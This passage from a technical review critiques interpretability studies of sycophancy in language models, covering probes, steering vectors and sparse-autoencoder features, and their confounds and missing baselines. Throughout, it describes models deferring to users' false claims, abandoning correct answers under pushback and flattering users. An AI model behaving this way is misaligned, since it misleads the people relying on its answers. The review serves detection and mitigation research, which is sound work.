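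They found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a single overactive agreement feature to produce both kinds of agreement. They conclude that the two kinds have distinct representations. But in the made-up example, which has one feature for agreement, one for correctness and none for sycophancy, a growing correctness signal produces the same fall.

A third feature could contribute as well. The model might represent whether the *user* is right, which is true in the cells for genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement. If agreement has strength s, correctness of the reply has strength t, and correctness of the user has strength r, all along perpendicular directions, the cosine with four equal cells is

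(s² − t² − r²) / (s² + t² + r²)

A cosine of 0.07 requires t² + r² to be about 0.87 times s², regardless of how the sum is divided between t² and r². A dedicated sycophancy feature would lower the cosine too. But cell averages alone cannot show that such a feature exists, because four averages have only three independent differences, and agreement, the reply's correctness and the user's correctness can account for all three.

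For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out of the activations the subspace spanned by its directions from all the data sets. Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced detection of sycophantic agreement to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.44 to 0.55. Removing the subspace for genuine agreement hurt detection of sycophantic agreement in early layers but not in later ones.

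This would also happen in the two-feature example, because the directions for the two kinds of agreement, u − v and u + v, are perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other intact. A more informative test would remove the general directions for agreement and correctness, then check whether any information about sycophantic agreement remained. Even then, the remaining information might only reflect that the user is wrong.

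The geometry therefore implies that the model represents more than agreement, but not that it has a separate sycophancy feature. This distinction matters little for detecting sycophancy, but it matters for claims that sycophantic and genuine agreement come from different mechanisms.

### Steering one kind of agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the claim about mechanisms by adding the directions to the residual stream as the model ran. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.63 percentage points on average across layers. The larger side effect on the other two behaviours averaged 1.02 points. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement changed its rate by 8.67 points, with a side effect of 0.40 points. Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model gave similar results, though steering praise in Llama changed its rate by 38.75 points with a side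 effect of 7.89 points.

The baselines make it hard to tell whether these figures show independence. Without steering, the model already agreed with every user who was right and almost no user who was wrong. Adding a direction for agreement in general would have raised agreement with false claims but not with true claims, where agreement was already at 100%. Subtracting the same direction would have lowered agreement with true claims and left agreement with false claims near zero. A single agreement feature could therefore produce the selective pattern in both experiments.

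Two features could produce a larger shift towards the user's answer when the user is wrong, even without any contribution from the baselines. Adding u − v pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they favour different answers and may cancel out when the user is right.

A harder test used TruthfulQA questions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. The unsteered model repeated false claims in nearly half of its replies, so a general agreement direction could have changed both rates. The table shows the rates under steering at layer 46 of Qwen3-30B, as percentages of all 2,451 replies.

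| Steering | Agreement with misinformation | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement subtracted | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Sycophantic agreement added | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Genuine agreement subtracted | 49.6 | 5.3 |
| Genuine agreement added | 50.7 | 9.1 |

The effects are much smaller, even though the steering strength was 32 instead of 4. They are still selective, and in different ways for the two directions, which a single agreement feature would not explain. But the low rate of genuine agreement exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting the sycophancy direction removed 4.5 of 49.8 points of agreement with misinformation (9%) and 0.2 of 6.2 points of genuine agreement (about 3%, or about five replies). This experiment also had no knowledge filter, so some of the agreement with misinformation may have come from ignorance.

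SYCON-Bench is closer to ordinary conversation, with users who build a false assumption into a question or press a false belief over several turns. Adding a direction for sycophantic agreement made the model fail to challenge the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The two directions hardly differed in their effect on how often the model reversed its stance, with slight increases of 0.14 and 0.10 reversals respectively. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted these directions to labelled replies from SYCON-Bench itself, so the result supports the method in a new setting but doesn't show that a direction learned from arithmetic works in conversation.

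### Attention heads and the "truthful" direction

A supervised direction can come from outside the residual stream, for example from one of the attention heads that work separately within each layer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares probes on individual heads with probes on the MLPs and the residual stream, using Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model answers a question from TruthfulQA, and the user objects with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The probes separate cases where the model then abandons a correct answer from cases where it keeps one.

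In Gemma, the residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate at layer 15, and the best MLP probe reached 97.3%. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes, yet steering worked best at those heads. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Where the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
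| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The random direction also helped Llama, so not all of Llama's improvement comes from the probes. On two other question sets, steering the heads lowered the rate by between 1 and 8 points. Instructing Llama to stay truthful in a system prompt worked about as well on one of those sets.

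A direction that only made a model stubborn would also reduce flips, but it would stop the model from correcting its mistakes. Subtraction using the published accuracies gives the share of all questions on which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. With steering, this share went from about 12% to 11% in Llama and from about 11% to 18% in Gemma. Steering therefore did more than make the models stubborn. In one Gemma example, it changed the final answer but not the deferential wording. The steered model still apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct" to question it, but then repeated its right answer.

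The researchers also compared their direction with a "truthful" direction that others had earlier fitted to tell true answers from false ones. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction improved both its first and second answers but hardly affected how often it gave in. The two directions shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads, and the average cosine between them within a head was −0.22. The researchers conclude from this that accuracy and resistance to deference depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

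The two-feature example would also give a slightly negative cosine. Abandoning a correct answer combines deference with error, so its direction should point partly away from truth. If the truthful direction is v and the sycophancy direction is s·u − t·v, a cosine of −0.22 means the error part, t, is a little under a quarter as strong as the deference part, s.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that limited overlap doesn't imply distinct mechanisms, because the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. Pandey ranked heads in twelve open models by how much their output changed between conditions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for distinguishing true from false statements, and the cosines within heads were between 0.43 and 0.81 in the models where they were measured. Silencing the shared heads in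 Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and changed accuracy on factual statements only from 69% to 70%. But silencing them in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points, so their role differs between models.

The studies disagree largely because they define sycophancy differently. Pandey compared prompts where the user states a wrong answer with prompts where the user states a right one, before the model has replied. The resulting direction represents the user being wrong, whatever the model does next, so we would expect it to overlap with a direction for false statements. The attention-head probes compare giving in with holding firm after the same kind of objection, so the two results can both be right. Pandey also fitted a direction for agreeing with claims that have no correct answer. It was nearly perpendicular to the correctness direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.14, which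 is consistent with separate features for agreement and correctness.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also finds that different kinds of pressure involve different attention heads. A stated opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)" enters the model through a small set of early heads, before the model retrieves an answer. Those heads carry the user's answer but little information about the correct one. An objection that names no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", involves other heads, which suppress the original answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main data use stated claims, while the attention-head probes use bare objections, so the two sets of directions may reflect different parts of the model.

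Correctness may not be a single feature either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes worked well on each other's data but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on replies where the model had changed its own answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the data together, including these replies, did well on every kind. A single direction can therefore work for both plain and sycophantic falsehoods, but training produced it only when the labelled examples included sycophancy. This favours labelling the target behaviour directly over assuming that any truth probe will work.

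Ying and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with cosines. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in their data. An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to all the others, where differences between probes may be noise. They propose weighting by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 and the average of −0.22 both use the ordinary cosine, so they describe the angles between the fitted directions but are a weaker guide to how much the detectors have in common.

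### Factual and opinion sycophancy

If sycophantic agreement combines agreement with error, a detector trained on opinions should perform worse when the user is making a factual mistake. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how well probes transfer between opinions and factual mistakes. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening of each conversation, in which either the user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it, or the user gave a strong opinion and the assistant took a more neutral position. The user then pushed back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it sycophantic or not. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels.

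Each final data set had 500 examples per class, with the average length balanced. The table gives the AUROC of the probes and of a control classifier that uses only which words the reply contains and is trained on the same kind of sycophancy it is tested on.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on factual | Trained on opinion | Trained on both | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
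| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. Steering showed the same difference. In Gemma, the opinion and factual vectors each changed both kinds of sycophancy by 64 to 82 points. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a largely unified representation of sycophancy and Llama has more distinct ones.

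The words-only control weakens this conclusion, especially for Gemma, where it came within 0.03 of the probes trained and tested on the same kind of sycophancy. This may be because Gemma's sycophantic sample replies in both settings begin by telling the user they are right to object. A probe that had learned to recognise this opening would transfer well even if the model represented the two kinds of sycophancy differently. In Llama, the control fell 0.03 to 0.08 short, so the activations seem to contain a little more information than the wording does.

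Llama's result also fits poorly with the two-feature example. Giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion both involve agreement, so their directions should have a clearly positive cosine. Llama's cosine is slightly negative, which suggests either that agreement takes different forms in the two settings or that the directions reflect accidental differences between the data sets. Baez and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that steering factual sycophancy in Llama had weak and less regular effects.

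Treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately still helped. With a single combined vector, Baez and colleagues could reduce Llama's rates of factual and opinion sycophancy only to 11% and 14% without spoiling too many replies. Separate vectors at separately chosen strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%. But none of their data include a user who is right, so they don't show whether the vectors also made Llama agree less often with such users.

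Probes are most useful when the text contains few signs of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares how well activation probes and text-only classifiers find the steps where a reasoning model commits to the user's suggestion. On two Qwen models, the methods performed equally well on weak and strong commitments together, but the probes led by 3 to 5 percentage points on strong commitments alone.

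A probe can be accurate even when the model depends little on the directions it finds. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave a Gemma-2 model personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14, probes identified the persona perfectly, while an AI judge reading the replies was right 57.8% of the time. Removing the persona directions, however, changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as erasing the whole layer did. Vennemeyer and colleagues' removal experiments can't rule out that the model also depends little on the directions for sycophantic agreement, because they measured whether detection and steering still worked, not whether the model stopped giving in.

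### When the labels say only "agree"

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), which tested whether a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, one user might say that cats are better pets than dogs and another that dogs are better, or one might say that the Earth is flat and another that it is round. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and to answer yes or no before explaining.

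On seven topics, including cats and dogs, tea and coffee, and summer and winter, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Buchan classed these topics as sycophantic. On established scientific and historical facts, the model almost always rejected the false side and usually accepted the true one.

Buchan computed a steering direction at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, then added it to the activations as the model replied. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89%, while agreement with the true side of the factual topics fell by 20%. Different starting rates don't explain the gap, since the five true statements that the model accepted most often started at 96% and fell by only 14%. The direction therefore weakened agreement in general, but it weakened shallow agreement far more.

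The casual prompt also seems to have hidden some of the damage from steering. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3 points with the casual prompt. The neutral prompt alone had already reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics to 5%, so adding steering did considerable harm for almost no benefit.

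Buchan found that the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. The steering direction nevertheless lay about equally within both subspaces. Buchan takes this to mean that researchers can read the distinction from the activations but can't use this direction to act on it. The claim that they can read the distinction is doubtful, because the two groups also differ in subject. One is mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other is about vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing. The difference between the subspaces might reflect these topics rather than why the model agreed.

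Buchan labelled examples differently from Vennemeyer and colleagues, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Buchan grouped examples only by whether the model agreed. On the factual topics, the model nearly always agreed with true statements and disagreed with false ones, so sycophantic agreement, as the grid defines it, hardly occurred. In the two-feature example, the difference between the two remaining cells is (u + v) − (−u + v) = 2u, the agreement feature alone. The opinion topics had no correct answer, so they could not add correctness to the direction either. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled agreement and correctness separately, and got a direction that depends on both.

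Buchan also read the activations before the model had begun to reply, at a fairly early layer, while Vennemeyer and colleagues read them after the reply was complete. Even labels for all four cells might not have separated sycophantic from genuine agreement where Buchan read the activations. Both findings can therefore be true. A labelled direction can distinguish the two kinds of agreement in a finished reply, while a direction fitted only to "agree" and "disagree" captures agreement in general.

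Buchan's test exposes the weakness in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main steering experiment. The test starts with high rates of both sycophantic and genuine agreement and pushes them down, so it can detect damage to genuine agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also checks its steering results for a general shift towards answering "Agree", for instance by reversing the order of the answer options. Vennemeyer and colleagues' closest equivalent is subtracting the sycophancy direction on TruthfulQA. Genuine agreement barely fell there, but it started at only 6.2%, and sycophantic agreement fell by less than a tenth.

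## Combining the two: labelled probes on dictionary features for sycophancy

Buchan's direction weakened both shallow agreement and agreement with true statements, and nobody could have predicted this from the direction's numbers. An SAE probe is meant to make such problems visible. The dictionary supplies latents that people can interpret, and the labels determine which ones the probe uses. If the probe relies on a latent for compliments, a researcher can notice this and remove the latent.

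The probe gives each latent a weight w_i and scores an activation x with

s(x) = b + Σ_i w_i f_i(x), where f_i(x) is the latent's activity.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. If every latent with a non-zero weight were active, the encoder's ReLUs would have no effect, and the score would be that of a dense probe with the direction Σ_i w_i e_i, a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from latents switching on and off, or from restricting the probe to a limited set of latents, which can stop it from fitting chance patterns in a small data set.

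This restriction should matter most when labels are scarce, and what counts as scarce depends on the model. Wu and Wei trained dense probes to recognise true statements, using activations from every layer. To get halfway from the error of guessing to its lowest error, the probe needed about 8,200 labels on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 240 on one with 72 billion.

### Accuracy on familiar data

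In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of probe on sycophancy. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models and public dictionaries for the models' MLPs. For each latent, they recorded the maximum and mean activity over a text. They joined these numbers across several layers and fitted a linear probe to them, using about 1,200 examples. They fitted a second probe to the raw activations from the same layers.

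The raw probe was 100% accurate on data of the same kind as its training data. The SAE probe was 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the data set and random seed. With 400 test activations, the 93% has a confidence interval of 90.5% to 95.5%, so the SAE probe was clearly worse at the low end of its range. The choice of layers probably favoured the SAE probe, because the researchers picked the combination that made the SAE probe most accurate.

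The same paper also reports nearly the opposite result. One passage gives about 60% for the raw probe and 80% for the SAE probe, again on familiar data, and the limitations section repeats these figures. The two pairs of figures cannot describe the same test. The passage cites an appendix, but that appendix gives the 100% and the 93% to 100%. Another appendix describes the SAE probe as less accurate, and O'Brien and colleagues treat the raw probe as a ceiling. The 60% and 80% are therefore most likely left over from an earlier version of the experiment. They could also come from a test on different data, but the paper doesn't describe one. The better-documented figures provide no evidence that the dictionary improved detection.

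Even 100% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects sycophancy, because the two classes also differ in other ways. The researchers had Google's Gemini answer each question in a plain version and in a version that included a false belief. One plain question asks what the German artists of Die Brücke are associated with, and the reply is Expressionism. The other version cites an expert panel that unanimously identified the artists as Impressionists, and the reply places them in the Impressionist movement. A probe could separate these examples perfectly by detecting the mention of the expert panel, without using the reply.

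The study has no baseline classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from this difference. Honest replies to prompts containing a false belief would have made a harder test. The researchers built such examples, but for fine-tuning the models. The design also includes no users who were right, so it has no cases of genuine agreement.

### Choosing latents by degree

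When a search for latents compares only two groups of text, any difference between the groups can make a latent rank highest. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to prevent this by grading the behaviour. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a prompt neutrally, then rewrite its reply three times, making it more sycophantic each time. The model also wrote three increasingly dismissive versions, again starting from the neutral reply. This gave seven levels, from −3 to +3.

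They then averaged each latent's activity at each level and kept the latents for which

ā_i(0) ≤ ā_i(+1) ≤ ā_i(+2) ≤ ā_i(+3)

They also kept latents whose average never fell on the way from 0 to −3, reasoning that an incidental feature is unlikely to increase in step with the behaviour.

This monotonicity filter is not very strict. If a latent's four averages came in random order, it would pass one time in 24. The dictionary has 65,536 latents, so about 2,700 would pass in each direction by chance if all their averages varied randomly. Latents that track anything the rewriting steadily changes will also pass, even if unrelated to sycophancy. Hedging, for instance, almost disappeared from the sycophantic replies. In the same layer, about 32% of the entries in the raw activation also had averages that moved steadily in one direction across the levels, which is too many for all of them to plausibly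 be specific to sycophancy.

To detect sycophancy, Bohacek and colleagues trained classifiers to sort replies into dismissive (level −3), neutral (0) and sycophantic (+3). They used logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the margin between classes. The familiar prompts came from an Anthropic data set in which a user describes themselves and asks a multiple-choice question about opinions. Another model generated similar prompts for three new domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

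| Latents used | Classifier | Familiar prompts | Non-US policy | Office life | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Logistic regression | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| All | SVM | 90.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Filtered | Logistic regression | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Filtered | SVM | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The researchers emphasise that the filtered SVM stayed at or above 98.3% accuracy in the new domains, while ordinary contrastive selection, which here means logistic regression on all the latents, fell to between 90.0% and 96.7%. But these two methods differ in their classifier as well as in the filter. When logistic regression was used both with and without the filter, the filter improved accuracy in two of the new domains and slightly reduced it in the third and on familiar prompts.

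The test sets are also small. Each new domain has 20 scenarios at three levels, or 60 replies, so one reply changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Across all 180 replies, the filter reduced errors from 16 to 2 with the SVM and from 14 to 8 with logistic regression. This is reasonable evidence that the filter helps, although the three replies to each scenario are not independent.

The table does not show that the dictionary helps, because every row uses dictionary features and there is no baseline probe on raw activations in the new domains. An appendix reports raw-activation probes on familiar prompts, with cross-validated accuracy of 95.2% in the same layer and up to 97.3% in two earlier layers. The same-layer accuracy varied by about 4 points between splits of the data, too much to distinguish it from the 96.7% and 98.3% in the table.

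The study's comparison with language models as judges is also hard to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions defined sycophancy as validating the user's premise, while the labels recorded how often the model had rewritten the reply. Gemini classified only 60% to 64% of the familiar replies correctly by those labels. A related judge gave the supposedly neutral replies an average sycophancy score of 6.0 on a scale from −10 to +10. A judge that calls such a reply sycophantic is counted as wrong, but it may be right.

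### What the chosen latents respond to

The levels grade deference, especially flattery. The instructions for each sycophantic rewrite call for more validation, enthusiasm and compliments while keeping the reply's core information. In one example, Liam, a barista, says that bands lose their artistic expression when they sign to a major label. The neutral reply already leans towards his view. At +3 the model gushes about his "profound insights", and at −3 it insults him. Nobody can say whether Liam is right, so the levels cannot separate sycophantic from genuine agreement.

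Bohacek and colleagues checked what their latents track by having a model rate 175 replies for seven attributes on a scale from 0 to 4. They correlated each rating with the combined activity of the chosen latents, then did the same for random sets of latents. The table shows the results for three of the attributes.

| Attribute | Rating at −3 | At 0 | At +1 | At +3 | Correlation with chosen latents | With random latents |
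|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Conforming to the user's belief | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct the user | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the latents track sycophancy and not surface confounds. But the latents did no better than random ones on the two attributes that bear on truthfulness, though failing to correct the user was rare at every level, so there was little variation for any latent to correlate with. In the new domains, the correlation was 0.67 with flattery and 0.16 with conforming, the latter again below that of random latents. The classifiers seem to detect praise at one end of the scale and rudeness at the other.

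Praise detectors are unlikely to help with the top row of the grid, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praise is nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement. All three new domains also consist of opinion questions, so the high accuracy there may not carry over to factual questions.

The dictionary made this limitation easy to see. The texts that most strongly activate the sycophantic latents are long strings of superlatives and titles, with phrases such as "Dearest Supreme Being". Anyone who reads a page of them will suspect that the latents detect praise, which would not be apparent from the weights of a dense probe trained on the same replies.

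A dictionary's descriptions can still mislead. One of the chosen latents was publicly described as "God's omnipresence and timeless nature", and another as responding to instructions for throat care with liquids or lozenges. The researchers wrote new descriptions based on the texts in their own data that activated each latent most strongly. The throat-care latent's new description is about praise for words that flow like nectar. The latent may well still respond to throat-care instructions, but a data set full of flattery would not reveal this.

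One of the latents for dismissive replies looks more relevant to truthfulness. It is publicly described as the assistant determining that something is incorrect or inconsistent. In these data it was most active when the model complained about oversimplified questions, and the new description reflects that. Testing the latent on factual errors would show whether the public description was better, but the study included no such errors.

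O'Brien and colleagues also value SAE probes for being readable. Their raw probe's weights were all close to zero, while a few latents in their SAE probe had much larger weights than the rest. This makes the SAE probe easier to inspect, but inspection can only catch confounds if someone works out what those latents respond to, and the researchers do not describe this for any of them.

Reading the list would be particularly useful where sycophancy and falsehood overlap. Pandey ranked dictionary latents by their relevance to sycophancy and to lying in four models. Between 21 and 41 of the top 100 latents were the same for both, at least 34 times as many as expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared more latents with lying than with sentiment, so positive or negative tone doesn't explain the overlap. Pandey's sycophancy prompts differ in whether the user is right, so many of the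 shared latents may respond to false claims. Most of the top 100 were not shared, and a search for deference would start with those.

### Comparing a neutral judgement with an explanation

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) again takes correctness into account. It uses dictionary features to compare how a model represents the truth when asked neutrally and when explaining itself to a user who is wrong. The resulting score resembles the knowledge filters described earlier, but it is based on activations rather than answers.

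Each item has a question, a right answer and a plausible wrong answer. The researchers first ask the model whether each answer is factually correct, without mentioning any user. They encode the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model says yes or no, and call the resulting list of latent activities z. They then rescale every latent to a common spread, written Norm(z), and fit a logistic regression that separates true claims from false ones:

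p(true) = σ(w · Norm(z) + b)

A penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses relatively few latents. Dividing the weights by their length gives a truth direction, v = w / ‖w‖. The neutral score for an item is then

T_raw = v · Norm(z_true)

where z_true comes from the prompt about the right answer.

Next, a user says they believe the wrong answer. The model explains in a few sentences whether the user is correct and gives its verdict on the last line. Averaging the latents over everything the model writes gives z_expl, and the explanation score is

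F_raw = v · Norm(z_expl)

The two scores come from different kinds of text, so the researchers rescale each of them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the evaluation set. Calling the results T and F, they define the hypocrisy gap as

H = T − F

An item that scores one standard deviation above average on T and one and a half below average on F has a gap of 2.5. This gap is meant to indicate that the model represented the right answer when asked neutrally, then argued for something it represents as less true.

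As a baseline, Shiromani and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the verdict that the user is incorrect from that of the verdict that the user is correct, both measured before the model had written any explanation. The table gives the AUROC for detecting replies that side with the user. The reversed columns use the same scores with the sign changed.

| Model | H | Baseline | Baseline reversed | T alone | F alone, reversed |
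|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a score ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. Reversing the score's sign turns every wrongly ranked pair into a correctly ranked one and vice versa, so the new AUROC is 1 minus the old one. The baseline of 0.42 for Gemma is therefore as informative as a detector with an AUROC of 0.58. Reversing the sign of the baselines cuts the advantage of H from 0.31 to 0.15 on Gemma, removes it on Qwen, and makes almost no difference on Llama.

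A user would need labelled examples of sycophancy to find out that the baseline has to be reversed, but not to know the sign of H, which follows from its definition. The original comparison is therefore fair for a user who has no such examples, but it exaggerates how much more information H gives about sycophancy than the model's own probabilities do.

Most of H's detection performance comes from the explanation score, F. On Gemma and Llama, F alone with its sign reversed did better than H, so including the neutral judgement, T, made detection worse. This isn't surprising for Llama, where T alone is no better than guessing but has the same weight as F in the formula. H did better than both F and T only on Qwen, but its interval there runs from 0.49 to 0.61.

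F was lower on sycophantic replies in all three models, which is some evidence that the direction represents truth rather than the answer "yes", though the evidence from Qwen is weak. The researchers fitted the direction at the point just before the model answers yes or no, so it could have represented "yes". But siding with the user amounts to saying yes, so F would then have been higher on sycophantic replies.

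To show that the dictionary helps, the study would have needed the same T, F and H with a truth direction fitted to raw activations.

Detecting agreement is also an odd test here, because the last line of each reply states whether the model agreed. The user is always wrong, so anyone who knows that can identify every sycophantic reply from that line alone. The average used in F also includes the line's tokens. A hypocrisy score is useful only if it adds information about what the model represented beforehand.

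The researchers therefore tested H on only the items where the truth probe had classified the right answer as true. The AUROC was 0.74 for Gemma, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.56 for Llama, much the same as before. But they had trained the probe to classify right answers as true, apparently on many of the same items, so its classification is weak evidence that the model knew the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues' knowledge filter is much stricter.

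H could in principle separate the two kinds of agreement. F should be high and the gap small when the user is right and the model explains why, while F should be low and the gap large when the user is wrong and the model defends the mistake. A model that wrongly contradicts a user who is right would also have a large gap, so H would measure departures from the truth in general. None of this has been tested, because the data contain no users who are right.

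Two further experiments changed the dictionary. Training new dictionaries on activations from the sycophancy task gave an AUROC of about 0.53 for H on factual questions in each of three models, below the baseline in two of them. Fine-tuning existing dictionaries gave 0.96 for Gemma-7B and 0.94 for Mistral-7B, against baselines of 0.69 and 0.73.

The fine-tuning procedure explains why these high scores are not a success for readable features. It minimises

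⟨z_expl, z_truth⟩ + λ‖z_expl + z_truth‖₁

The first term is the inner product of the latents from the explanation and the neutral prompt. Minimising it pushes the two apart, although Shiromani and colleagues say that it aligns them. If latent activations cannot be negative, the term is smallest when the two texts have no active latents in common. The formula also has no term for reconstructing the original activation, which is what makes a sparse autoencoder a dictionary.

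The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to keep the fine-tuned latents interpretable, and they describe the result as a specialised diagnostic tool. The tool is close to a supervised method because it learns from paired examples of the contrast it later measures. The researchers do not make clear whether the evaluation excluded the items used for fine-tuning. A dense classifier trained on the same pairs would have been the natural comparison.

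### Changing the model with the chosen features

O'Brien and colleagues built their SAE probe mainly to decide which parts of a model to retrain. They multiplied each latent's weight by its decoder direction and summed the results into a single vector, Σ_i w_i d_i. They treated each entry of this vector as a neuron and selected the largest entries, about 3% of the total. They then fine-tuned only the MLP weights connected to those neurons, using examples that paired prompts containing a false belief with honest replies.

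At this stage, the readable latents have been summed into one dense direction and are no longer separate. The researchers repeated the procedure with the raw probe, so this experiment does include a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers from each model that matched the user's views in three opinion tests.

| Test | 2B: untrained | 2B: raw probe | 2B: SAE probe | 9B: untrained | 9B: raw probe | 9B: SAE probe |
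|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91 | 50 | 50 | 99 | 80 | 83 |
| Philosophy | 90 | 54 | 50 | 99 | 70 | 61 |
| Politics | 50 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 92 | 86 |

Sycophancy fell on language research and philosophy but rose sharply on politics. In the smaller model, it rose from 50% to 80% with the SAE probe and to 86% with the raw probe, but the written summary lists politics among the tests where sycophancy decreased. The fine-tuning evidently did not teach the models to ignore the user's views in general.

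A score of 50% is also ambiguous. The model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral answer, so it would score about 50% if it ignored the user or if it picked answers at random. Its accuracy on ordinary questions in the same format would help distinguish these cases.

The SAE probe led to less sycophancy than the raw probe in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few points. But on three of the four tests in Syco-Bench, which measures flattery and deference, the larger 9B model did better with the raw probe. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the SAE probe worked better for the smaller model and the raw probe for the larger one.

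The two probes selected very different neurons, yet the outcomes were broadly similar. Perhaps the choice of neurons hardly matters and the outcomes depend mostly on the training examples. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen neurons on the same examples would have tested this, and it is the most important baseline missing from the fine-tuning experiment.

Bohacek and colleagues changed the model's behaviour without retraining it by setting their sycophantic latents to zero as the model ran. A judge model checked each reply to 50 opinion scenarios for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and the score is the share of these signs it found. Setting the latents to zero gave a score of 0.33 (spread 0.27). Persona vectors, which are labelled directions in the raw activations, gave 0.43 (spread 0.21).

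The difference is 15 of 150 judgements. If the spreads are standard deviations across scenarios, the difference is about twice its standard error, which would be borderline evidence even for a single planned comparison. The evidence is weaker than that because 0.33 was the best score among ten versions of the method, and the other nine scored between 0.37 and 0.48. A short system prompt telling the model not to agree with users who are wrong also scored 0.33. The results table has no score for the unsteered model, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

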